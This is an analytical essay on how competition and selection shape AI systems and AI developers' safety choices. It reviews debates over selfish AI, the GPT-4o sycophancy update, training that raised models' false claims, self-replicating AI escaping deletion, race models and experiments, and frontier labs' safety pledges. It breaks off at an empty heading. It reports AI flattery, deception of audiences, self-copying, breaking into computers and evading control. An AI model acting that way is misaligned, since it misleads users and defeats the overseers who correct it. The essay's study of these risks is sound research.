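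Symbolic AI had its own period of generous funding and suitable machines, so merit explains the field's broad shift from hand-written rules to learning from data better than money and chips do. It is much less clear that merit explains why transformers are used more than other neural networks, because none of the others has had comparable support at today's scale.

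## How users and markets select the traits of AI models

People copy, adapt, buy and abandon finished AI models, as well as the methods behind them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues that this exposes models to natural selection, and that the ones that spread furthest will probably have traits that are bad for people. He calls these traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system has any intentions.

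### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Models vary. Companies, armies and private users want different things, so developers build and customise many models.
2. Later models resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing models, reuse designs and training data, and imitate competitors' products.
3. Some models spread more than others. A model that is more accurate or cheaper to run gains more users and more imitators.
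4. Competition favours selfish traits. Models that put their own spread ahead of human interests will usually leave more successors.

The first three are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and today's models clearly meet them. The dispute is mostly about the fourth, which Hendrycks supports with hypothetical cases. A business agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will sometimes earn more. A firm is more likely to switch off a system it can easily do without than one its daily operations depend on. A model can also attract users by merely seeming useful. Hendrycks warned in 2023 that people who try to reward true answers will also reward false ones that match their beliefs, which encourages flattery.

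Nobody in these cases wants selfish AI, but careful developers cannot prevent it on their own because less careful ones can build models that outcompete theirs.

Hendrycks argues that competition has already made AI less safe, citing the move from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that even their developers don't fully understand. That loss of understanding is real, but neural networks replaced hand-written rules largely because they worked better. The example therefore shows that selection for performance can reduce safety as a side effect. It doesn't show selection for deception or self-preservation.

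### Breeding can produce tameness

Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, and people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich use this example against Hendrycks's fourth premise in *The Selfish Machine?*. A dog that attacks people will often leave no puppies, because people kill it or stop it from breeding.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. In his first three premises, the term covers anything that meets Lewontin's conditions, including selective breeding. But the evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes mainly from wild animals, whose reproduction nobody controls. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. AI models are domesticated by this standard, since people decide which ones to develop, release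 and withdraw.

The result then depends on who selects and for what. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing, so a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI systems would probably become selfish if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations.

A model might hide its bad traits from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a model must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to an argument about natural selection, but it is less reassuring about safety, because the selfishness could come from training or from the drive for self-protection that Omohundro described. Boudry and Friederich leave that possibility outside the scope of their paper.

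### Customers as breeders

Companies choose which models to release, but they need customers. The economist Tyler Cowen made this point in *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a March 2026 post on Marginal Revolution. Someone who likes an OpenAI model will probably buy the next one, which gives the company money and a reason to keep the traits that customer liked. Cowen thinks this pressure rewards usefulness and flattery and is fairly benign.

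In evolution, a preference can spread even though it harms those who have it. For example, women who prefer unfaithful men may have sons who father many children. Cowen sees nothing comparable in the market for AI. He is more worried about armies, which would select models for effective killing and extreme obedience. But he thinks the danger there comes from the people giving the orders.

Cowen's optimism depends on customers choosing what is good for themselves and for others. Markets should work best against faults that buyers notice and suffer from themselves. In aviation, an example that Boudry and Friederich use, airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it, and a serious failure can ruin an airline. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. By contrast, someone who enjoys a model's flattery may never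 find out how it harmed them. And when a company uses a model to write false advertisements, the people who suffer are not the model's customers.

Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that general-purpose AI can fail in many more ways than aircraft and nuclear reactors, and that engineers understand its inner workings less well. They expect both differences to make regulation harder, but see no reason why either should favour selfishness.

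### The flattering GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had begun to flatter them. OpenAI wrote that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which trained the model towards answers users approved of. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the flattery. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

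User approval mattered again after training, because OpenAI tests promising versions on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences and usage. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the new version slightly "off", but that OpenAI launched it because the user trial went well. The new version's traits therefore came from both deliberate training on user signals and selection by users, with OpenAI making the final choice.

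If trial users prefer a version of a model that tells them pleasant falsehoods, the company is more likely to release that version to everyone and to build on it. This counts against Boudry's claim in *What Does AI Want?* that nothing about a deployed model's future spread depends on how well it deceives anyone, though the claim may be true of a single running copy.

OpenAI soon withdrew the update. It said it had given too much weight to immediate approval and too little to users' longer-term preferences (The Decoder, 2025). People can like individual flattering answers but still come to dislike the model.

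The reversal was easy because OpenAI controlled the service and could restore the earlier version, which users were asking for. The episode doesn't show what a company would do if its customers kept preferring flattery and a competitor supplied it. Milder flattery also continued after the withdrawal. Cowen lists it among the traits already visible in 2026, and Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, complains that current models are annoyingly sycophantic. Both are reporting impressions rather than measurements, but their impressions fit a market in which users object only to the flattery they notice.

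### Models trained to win an audience

Training on approval might also make models less truthful. El and Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people who chose between two messages.

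The researchers trained each model in two ways. One method used only the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. They then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task, using GPT-4o to look for false claims and other harmful content. Training with comments gave these results:

| Model and task | Win rate against the original | Messages with false claims, before and after |
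|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods and all five measures of harm, which also included populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The two exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which contained fewer false claims after training with either method. The paper's best-known figures are less comparable than they look. Its abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods, and the election figures come from different models as well.

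False claims explain very little of the improvement in sales. Llama's new pitches won 55.9 per cent of the time, but the share with false claims rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if each additional false claim had turned an even contest into a certain win, this would have added less than 0.2 points to the win rate. The dishonesty looks more like a by-product of learning to persuade than the reason for the models' success. A developer might therefore be able to remove much of it without losing many customers, though explicit instructions to stick to the facts did not prevent the problem.

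El and Zou checked one case with real people, and the gain in persuasiveness carried over. Participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), almost exactly the simulated result.

The behaviour resulted from deliberate training on audience signals. The simulated audience selected messages, but no model lost customers or gained imitators, so the experiment does not test whether honest companies would go out of business. The researchers trained small add-on components and left the original models intact, so anyone could easily restore the earlier behaviour by removing the add-ons.

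### How open models change as people adapt them

Developers cannot take back the copies once they have published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Laufer and colleagues analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to trace what happens to them after publication. The site had more than three million models by 2026, according to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026).

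Some models leave far more descendants than others. In a study by Laufer and colleagues, one IBM model had 146 descendants, including 18 that people had made from it directly. Only two of those 18 had descendants of their own. The researchers did not measure which traits produced this uneven success. They concentrated on how models differed from their parent models.

These differences had a clear direction. The licence changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, usually from a more restrictive one to a more permissive one. A single ordering of the 20 most common licences matched 84 per cent of the changes. The listed task changed in 23 per cent of cases, and 95 per cent of those changes fitted a single ordering that ran from basic processing of text or sound to translation and text generation, and then to classification. Adapted models were listed with fewer languages than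 their parents, and shifted strongly towards English.

An adapted model's description was also, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of these shorter descriptions contained a phrase showing that software had generated them. Records were lost in the hypothetical software example too, but here the loss happens during copying, and nobody has shown that poorly documented models attract more imitators.

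In terms of the Price equation, these findings concern transmission. Users may influence it, since people who adapt models for an English-speaking market have good reason to specialise in English. Detecting selection by users would require comparing how many descendants models with permissive and restrictive licences have. Selection could instead favour restrictive licences, because some of them belong to well-known base models from Google and Meta.

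The original developers have little power to reverse these changes. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes an adapted model to pass on its terms, yet people who change the licence most often switch to the permissive Apache or MIT licences. They may be ignoring Google's terms or just accepting a default setting. It is unclear which, because the study relies on labels and descriptions. These may also not reflect what a model can do, since one labelled as English-only may still work in other languages.

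Traits can also disappear by chance. Gilestro studied models that learn from the output of earlier models. Each new model sees only a sample of that output, so a rare ability may be missing from the sample and disappear even though nobody selected against it. In one experiment, an image generator repeatedly trained on its own output went from 30 kinds of image to one within 15 generations. Mixing in about 10 per cent real images preserved all 30. Developers can prevent this kind of loss fairly easily, but someone who saw only the result could easily mistake it for the effect of user preferences.

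### When people lose control of copying

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on people controlling which models reproduce. In a 2026 PNAS paper on "evolvable AI", the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels examine how people could lose that control. Their abstract contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes.

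Boudry discusses an example of each. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites coding agents, and their scores on tests chosen by people largely determine which agents have descendants. Tierra is a simulated world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chooses the winners there, and parasites and deception have evolved.

Selection for intelligence is one way AI development could shift from breeding to an ecosystem. Farmers mostly bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't help an animal escape. Developers want more intelligent models, and *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that this will make models better at deceiving people and evading control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control.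 But chess programs can only choose moves on a board, so they are weak evidence about agents that write code and use the internet.

A company may select for obedience, but people who adapt its open models can then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry compares these people to the thousands of farmers who bred crops without a central plan, and says that any resulting harm comes from human aims. The source of the harm may not matter to the victims, but it affects the remedy, because laws and liability can change what people select for.

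Attempts to remove escaped AI systems could make them harder to control. Suppose a million copies of a system are running without permission, and one in a thousand has an inherited trait that helps it avoid deletion. If a clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of those with the trait, copies with the trait will make up about 5 per cent of the survivors. If the survivors multiply and the same clean-up is repeated, that share rises to about 71 per cent after the second round and 99 per cent after the third. Only a clean-up that removes every copy avoids this, which is why Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction.

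Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry points out that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, but a badly bred dog could not make thousands of copies of itself, as an AI system might.

The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. Müller and colleagues accept that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that they make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry thinks some systems will probably escape eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But computer viruses don't improve themselves, and his optimism depends on no escaped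 system improving too fast for defenders to respond. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

They still disagree about how close the danger is. Copying alone doesn't settle that, because uncontrolled evolution also requires Lewontin's other conditions, variation and differential success, without people choosing which variants spread. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds for when a system has enough of these features to justify controls. Rana and Singh would assess the whole system around a model, because a model that cannot evolve alone might do so as part of a system that copies, alters and selects agents.

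## Models and experiments on races between developers

Companies compete to finish models first, as well as to win users and market share with finished models. A race is competition in which being first or ahead brings a large reward and safety work slows developers down. Each developer may then cut safety work because it expects its rivals to do so, even if all of them would prefer to be careful. Most research on races uses mathematical models. More recently, researchers have had people and language models play a simplified race.

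### The precipice model

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and the race works like this:

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s wins.
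4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care who wins. When µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

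In a race between two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, where neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each team's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level. If both choose complete safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.536. Both teams therefore have an incentive to lower their safety.

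Once both teams have cut their safety level to 0.5, neither gains by cutting it further. A team that went down to 0.4 would again win 59.5 per cent of the time, but its payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.238. Both teams choosing 0.5 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The probability of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed completely safe.

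The same reasoning works for n teams. A small cut ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ / (e·n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety, and a greater role for capability increases it.

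The model also covers teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
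| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when the teams have no information about capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so it has no reason to overtake once s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e. With two teams, the average lead is a third, so when e = 1 the average risk of disaster is two thirds.

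More competitors usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only the weaker teams take risks with safety, and a weak team rarely wins against four others. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

Teams in this model never go out of business or copy each other, so there is no selection, and the danger comes from teams that calculate correctly. The model does pass the intention test, because in the first example both teams would prefer complete safety but neither chooses it.

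### When unsafe strategies spread by imitation

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a model that includes selection. A hundred developers race in pairs, and each tends to copy the strategies of those who earn more. Some always work safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers work faster and save the cost of precautions, but they lose the round's income if they are found out, and they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned.

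In a short race the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, and p is the probability of a setback. If 1 stands for the whole prize spread over the rounds a safe developer needs, the average payoffs per round are roughly:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer earns | 1.5 × (1 − p) | 0.75 × (1 − p) |

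If the risk p is 0.6, an unsafe developer earns 0.6 against a safe rival and 0.3 against an unsafe one, while a safe developer earns 0.5 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one. Unsafe play earns more in both cases, so it spreads, and everyone ends up with 0.3 instead of 0.5. Han and colleagues find that unsafe play spreads and lowers the average payoff for any risk between 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, safe strategies spread without help. Below 0.33, unsafe play spreads and gives developers a higher average payoff than safe play. For an unsafe speed of s, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

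The payoffs imply that the range of conflict divides further at p = 0.67. Above that value, a single unsafe developer among safe ones earns less than they do. Unsafe play still has the advantage in a mixed population, because a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe rival. But if all developers could be persuaded to start out safe, most would have little reason to switch. Below 0.67, they would need some incentive or constraint to stay safe.

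Regulation helps in this model only where unsafe play spreads and does harm. At a risk of 10 per cent, a rule that made everyone work safely would lower the average payoff by about a quarter, from 0.675 to 0.5. In long races, where income earned during the race outweighs the prize, safe strategies usually dominate, and at low risk developers would do better with less monitoring. Regulation is needed more often when more teams compete. In a short race with more than two teams, safe play no longer spreads without regulation, even at high risk, because a single reckless team can take the prize.

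The warning about regulation depends on how the model measures payoffs and welfare. It averages payoffs per round, so a prize that arrives in two thirds of the time counts for 1.5 times as much. If only the size of the prize counted, universal unsafe play would not beat universal safe play in a short race at any level of risk. The model defines welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public. A version in which rivals share the setbacks gives the same results for short races, but it leaves out that harm too. The model gives good reason to ask how much would be lost by a delay, but it is a poor basis for saying that regulation would be a mistake when the risk of disaster is 30 per cent.

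### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game online for money. Each participant ran an imaginary company against one anonymous competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

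In each round, the players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

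In two of the three versions, players could expect much more if both always chose Safe than if both always chose Unsafe. Over a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent.

The researchers' main predictions, registered in advance, were that people would play more safely when the risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that their general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. But from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gambles did not predict how they played.

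When the risk was 10 per cent, the rate was 64 per cent, a difference that just reached statistical significance. But the researchers added this version after seeing the first results, and recruited a different mix of people for it. South Africans made up 69 per cent of this group, compared with 23 per cent of the group that faced a 60 per cent risk. In regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the level of risk had no significant effect.

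Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In a regression without interactions between the predictors, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. The effect stayed significant in all four main regressions that included it. It was weaker in the preregistered type of analysis, where it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) and the player's own last move was the strongest predictor. That analysis gives each pair its own baseline, which may absorb some of the escalation within pairs.

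The evidence for the title is much weaker. In the two simpler regressions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The expected effect, more unsafe play by those behind, appears only in the two regressions that let the influence of race position vary with both players' last moves. It is significant in only one of them (p = 0.048), and that estimate applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates instead show more unsafe play by those ahead. This situation was more common, since participants chose Unsafe more often than Safe.

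"Drives" in the title is also too strong. Nobody assigned players to be ahead or behind, and unsafe moves put a player ahead, so a player's position partly reflects earlier choices. The researchers say that their regressions show associations, not causes. Trailing players could also have chosen Unsafe without any fear of losing, because under the game's rules a player who stays behind never faces a setback and Unsafe pays more in every round. A title about players answering unsafe moves with unsafe moves would have fitted the results better.

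The researchers compared the results with an evolutionary model. When players reliably copy whoever earns more, the model predicts almost universal unsafe play at 10 and 60 per cent and almost none at 90. Real players showed no such drop, so to fit their behaviour the researchers had to make copying much less reliable, with a player imitating someone who earned 50 units more only about 62 per cent of the time. The model can then roughly reproduce the pattern, but the fit is weak evidence that selection produced the pattern.

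The prediction for 90 per cent results from the rules. The winning strategy there plays Safe first and then copies the rival. Against an unsafe rival, it stays half a step behind for the whole race, so it can play Unsafe from the second round on while the rival takes all the risk.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, with 60 records of play from each, and compared them with 340 of the human participants. Over the first five rounds, they chose Unsafe at these rates:

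| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The averages don't show how differently people and the models played. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used two and GPT-5-nano played one of three mostly safe patterns 95 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

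The models also reacted to different things. The rival's last move best predicted what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent.

A sentence in the prompt could override most of this. The researchers described the imaginary company's executive as having one of six levels of appetite for risk. In the models they tested this way, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points from the lowest level to the highest. The table is therefore not a ranking of how safely these models would behave elsewhere.

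It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues thoroughly tested comprehension in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race in only 22 per cent of tests and worked out expected payoffs in 17 per cent. Larger models may do much better, but without the same test it is hard to tell whether a cautious move is a considered choice or a reaction to the word "unsafe".

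The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent, so adding players had no consistent effect. These differences are hard to interpret because changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often in last place (33 per cent) than in the lead (20 per cent). When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it played Unsafe more often in the lead. The researchers suspect that players already inclined to be unsafe get ahead, a problem that also affects the human data.

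### When rivals hold back

Competition does not always lead to a race, because a disaster that would ruin every company gives each one a selfish reason to hold back. Some models show when that reason is strong enough to prevent a race.

In January 2026 the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms in that position. Each firm decides when to stop developing for good, and development carries the risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 2 per cent. If the risk of disaster that month is 1 per cent, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 3 per cent, the firm would rather stop if its rival does too.

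The outcome then depends on how quickly each firm can tell that the other has stopped. If each notices immediately, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the gain, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If they notice too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. Distrust has a similar effect, because a firm that thinks its rival may never stop has less to gain from stopping. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm then has more reason to wait for the other to stop first.

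This only seems to contradict the precipice model, where information increases the danger. The two models are about different kinds of information. Teams in the precipice model learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice, while the firms here learn what a rival has just done and can respond to it.

In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is a risk only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Suppose that full-speed development by both firms would raise their profits by 10 per cent a year, and that safety research can keep up with half that speed. Developing only as fast as safety research allows would then raise profits by 5 per cent a year. The two firms together gain from racing only if it adds less than about 5 percentage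 points a year to the risk of disaster.

Each firm is also tempted to get ahead, so the outcome that is best for both may not happen. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing when it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research favours pacing, while secret progress makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In both models the firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so any concern for the public would make restraint easier.

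*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies that divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and making more capable AI. Safety knowledge builds up, and a year of it cuts the later danger by almost two thirds. In the model, companies that race take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human experts in every field, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. If they all followed the slower pace that is best for them as a group, it would take 69 months and the probability would fall to about 4 per cent.

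Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario rather than deriving them, and then sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose to go that fast. In the model, impatience and indifference to the risk imposed on others explain only a small part of this speed, so competition to be first has to explain the rest. If real companies would go more slowly, or if the danger is smaller, competition may matter much less.

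In this model, each company races harder when there are more companies, but openness can reverse the effect. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace best for the group. This is a limiting case, because real companies publish late and keep some work secret.

### What the models leave out

This work assumes, without testing, that safety slows developers down. The precipice model subtracts safety from capability, and the experiment awards 1.5 steps for Unsafe and one for Safe. The results show what follows from such a trade-off, but not whether it exists or how large it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome, and the experiment includes none of them.

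The experiment also leaves out shared risk, the main reason for restraint in the models by Fudenberg and Koh. Risk in the experiment is private, so a setback ruins the winner but doesn't affect the loser's earnings. If either player's recklessness could have ruined both, staying behind would have been no protection. People might then have tried harder to keep each other safe, or they might have given up on safety once a rival had taken the risk for both of them. Fernández Domingos and Han list private risk among the limits of their study. They also kept the competition the same in every version and had no group without a rival, so they couldn't measure how much of the unsafe play came from competing.

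Real races have few participants, and they know one another. Leaders of frontier companies meet, watch each other's releases and sign joint statements such as *Pacing the Frontier*. The participants in the experiment could not talk, had no reputation to protect and played for a few pounds. Talking might have helped them agree to choose Safe, or deceive each other. The evolutionary model resembles the AI industry even less, because it has a hundred developers who copy whoever earns most, while the industry has a handful of companies with their own plans.

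Some of the researchers point out similar limitations in this kind of modelling. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe many evolutionary models of people and AI systems as highly stylised and call for closer links to experiments and real-world data. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players, such as the United States and China. It acknowledges that the real race may have more players and that the model fixes the speed of safety learning in advance.

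The assumed trade-off between safety and speed matters most, as a small change to the precipice model shows. Safety work might also make a system more reliable and easier to improve, so that a team recovers a fraction k of the speed it gives up. The winner is then the team with the highest c − (1 − k)s, and the equilibrium level of safety becomes µ / (e·n·(1 − k)), up to a maximum of 1. In the first example, where two hostile teams know nothing about their capabilities, the probability of disaster falls from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent if safety work recovers a fifth of the lost speed. If it recovers half, both teams choose complete safety, although they are as hostile as before.

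## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

The race models show what companies would do if safety work slowed them down and winning mattered enough. Since the summer of 2026, leaders of several frontier companies have said publicly that they want the option of going more slowly, so their conduct is now a rough version of the intention test. If competition sets the pace, we would expect companies either to continue at full speed regardless of what their leaders want, or to slow down and lose ground. The record is mixed, because companies have made safety promises conditional on what rivals do, but OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training in 2026 without waiting for anyone else.

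### Safety promises with an eye on rivals

Many frontier AI companies publish a safety policy, which lists dangerous abilities to test for and the protections that a model with those abilities would need. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy to let it adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections, and promised to announce any such adjustment. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, mentions the clause while arguing that one company can restrain itself far more easily than competing companies can sustain restraint together.

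Other companies made similar changes. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it made that promise more conditional, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

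These clauses resemble a strategy in Han and colleagues' race model that starts out safe and then copies the rival's last move. This strategy can keep every company careful until one makes a careless release, which could give several others an excuse to do the same at once. The clauses are weak evidence of what forced the change, because a company that simply wanted to move faster would offer the same justification.

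Shorter testing is similarly ambiguous. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days for safety checks that had once taken months. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient tests, some of them automated. Haste and efficiency could both be factors, since a company in a hurry has a good reason to automate its tests, and the number of days is a poor measure of how thorough the tests were.

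OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded with caution as one of their aims. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project came close to human-level AI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he and his colleagues founded the company to reduce the risk from everyone's AI, partly by setting an example that competitors would have to match. He concedes that the example works better when the company is in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

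Two cautious companies ended up racing each other, which looks like a drive that passes the replacement test, but there are two reasons to discount this evidence. First, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought many of its convictions with them, including the belief that they should be at the frontier. Second, looking only at frontier companies excludes any cautious company that declined to build frontier models, so the cautious ones that remain will all have joined the race.

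### What employees asked for and what some did

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* has signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Thinking Machines, so people at directly competing companies share the wish for an option to slow down. They ask for tools that would build on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models. They set no date or level of danger at which a slowdown should begin, and they do not commit their employers to anything.

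Some went further in personal comments. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before governments got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Gao's claim is more useful than the statement for testing whether competition sets the pace, because a company could prove it wrong by stopping unilaterally.

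Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but thought the company was trying its best. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several other prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic by late November.

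Resignations can change a company by selection. Suppose one employee in ten is worried enough to want to stop, and half of those people leave. The share who want to stop falls to about one in nineteen, although nobody has changed their mind. Hiring can reverse this, and Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. Nobody has published figures showing which effect is larger.

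### OpenAI's two pauses

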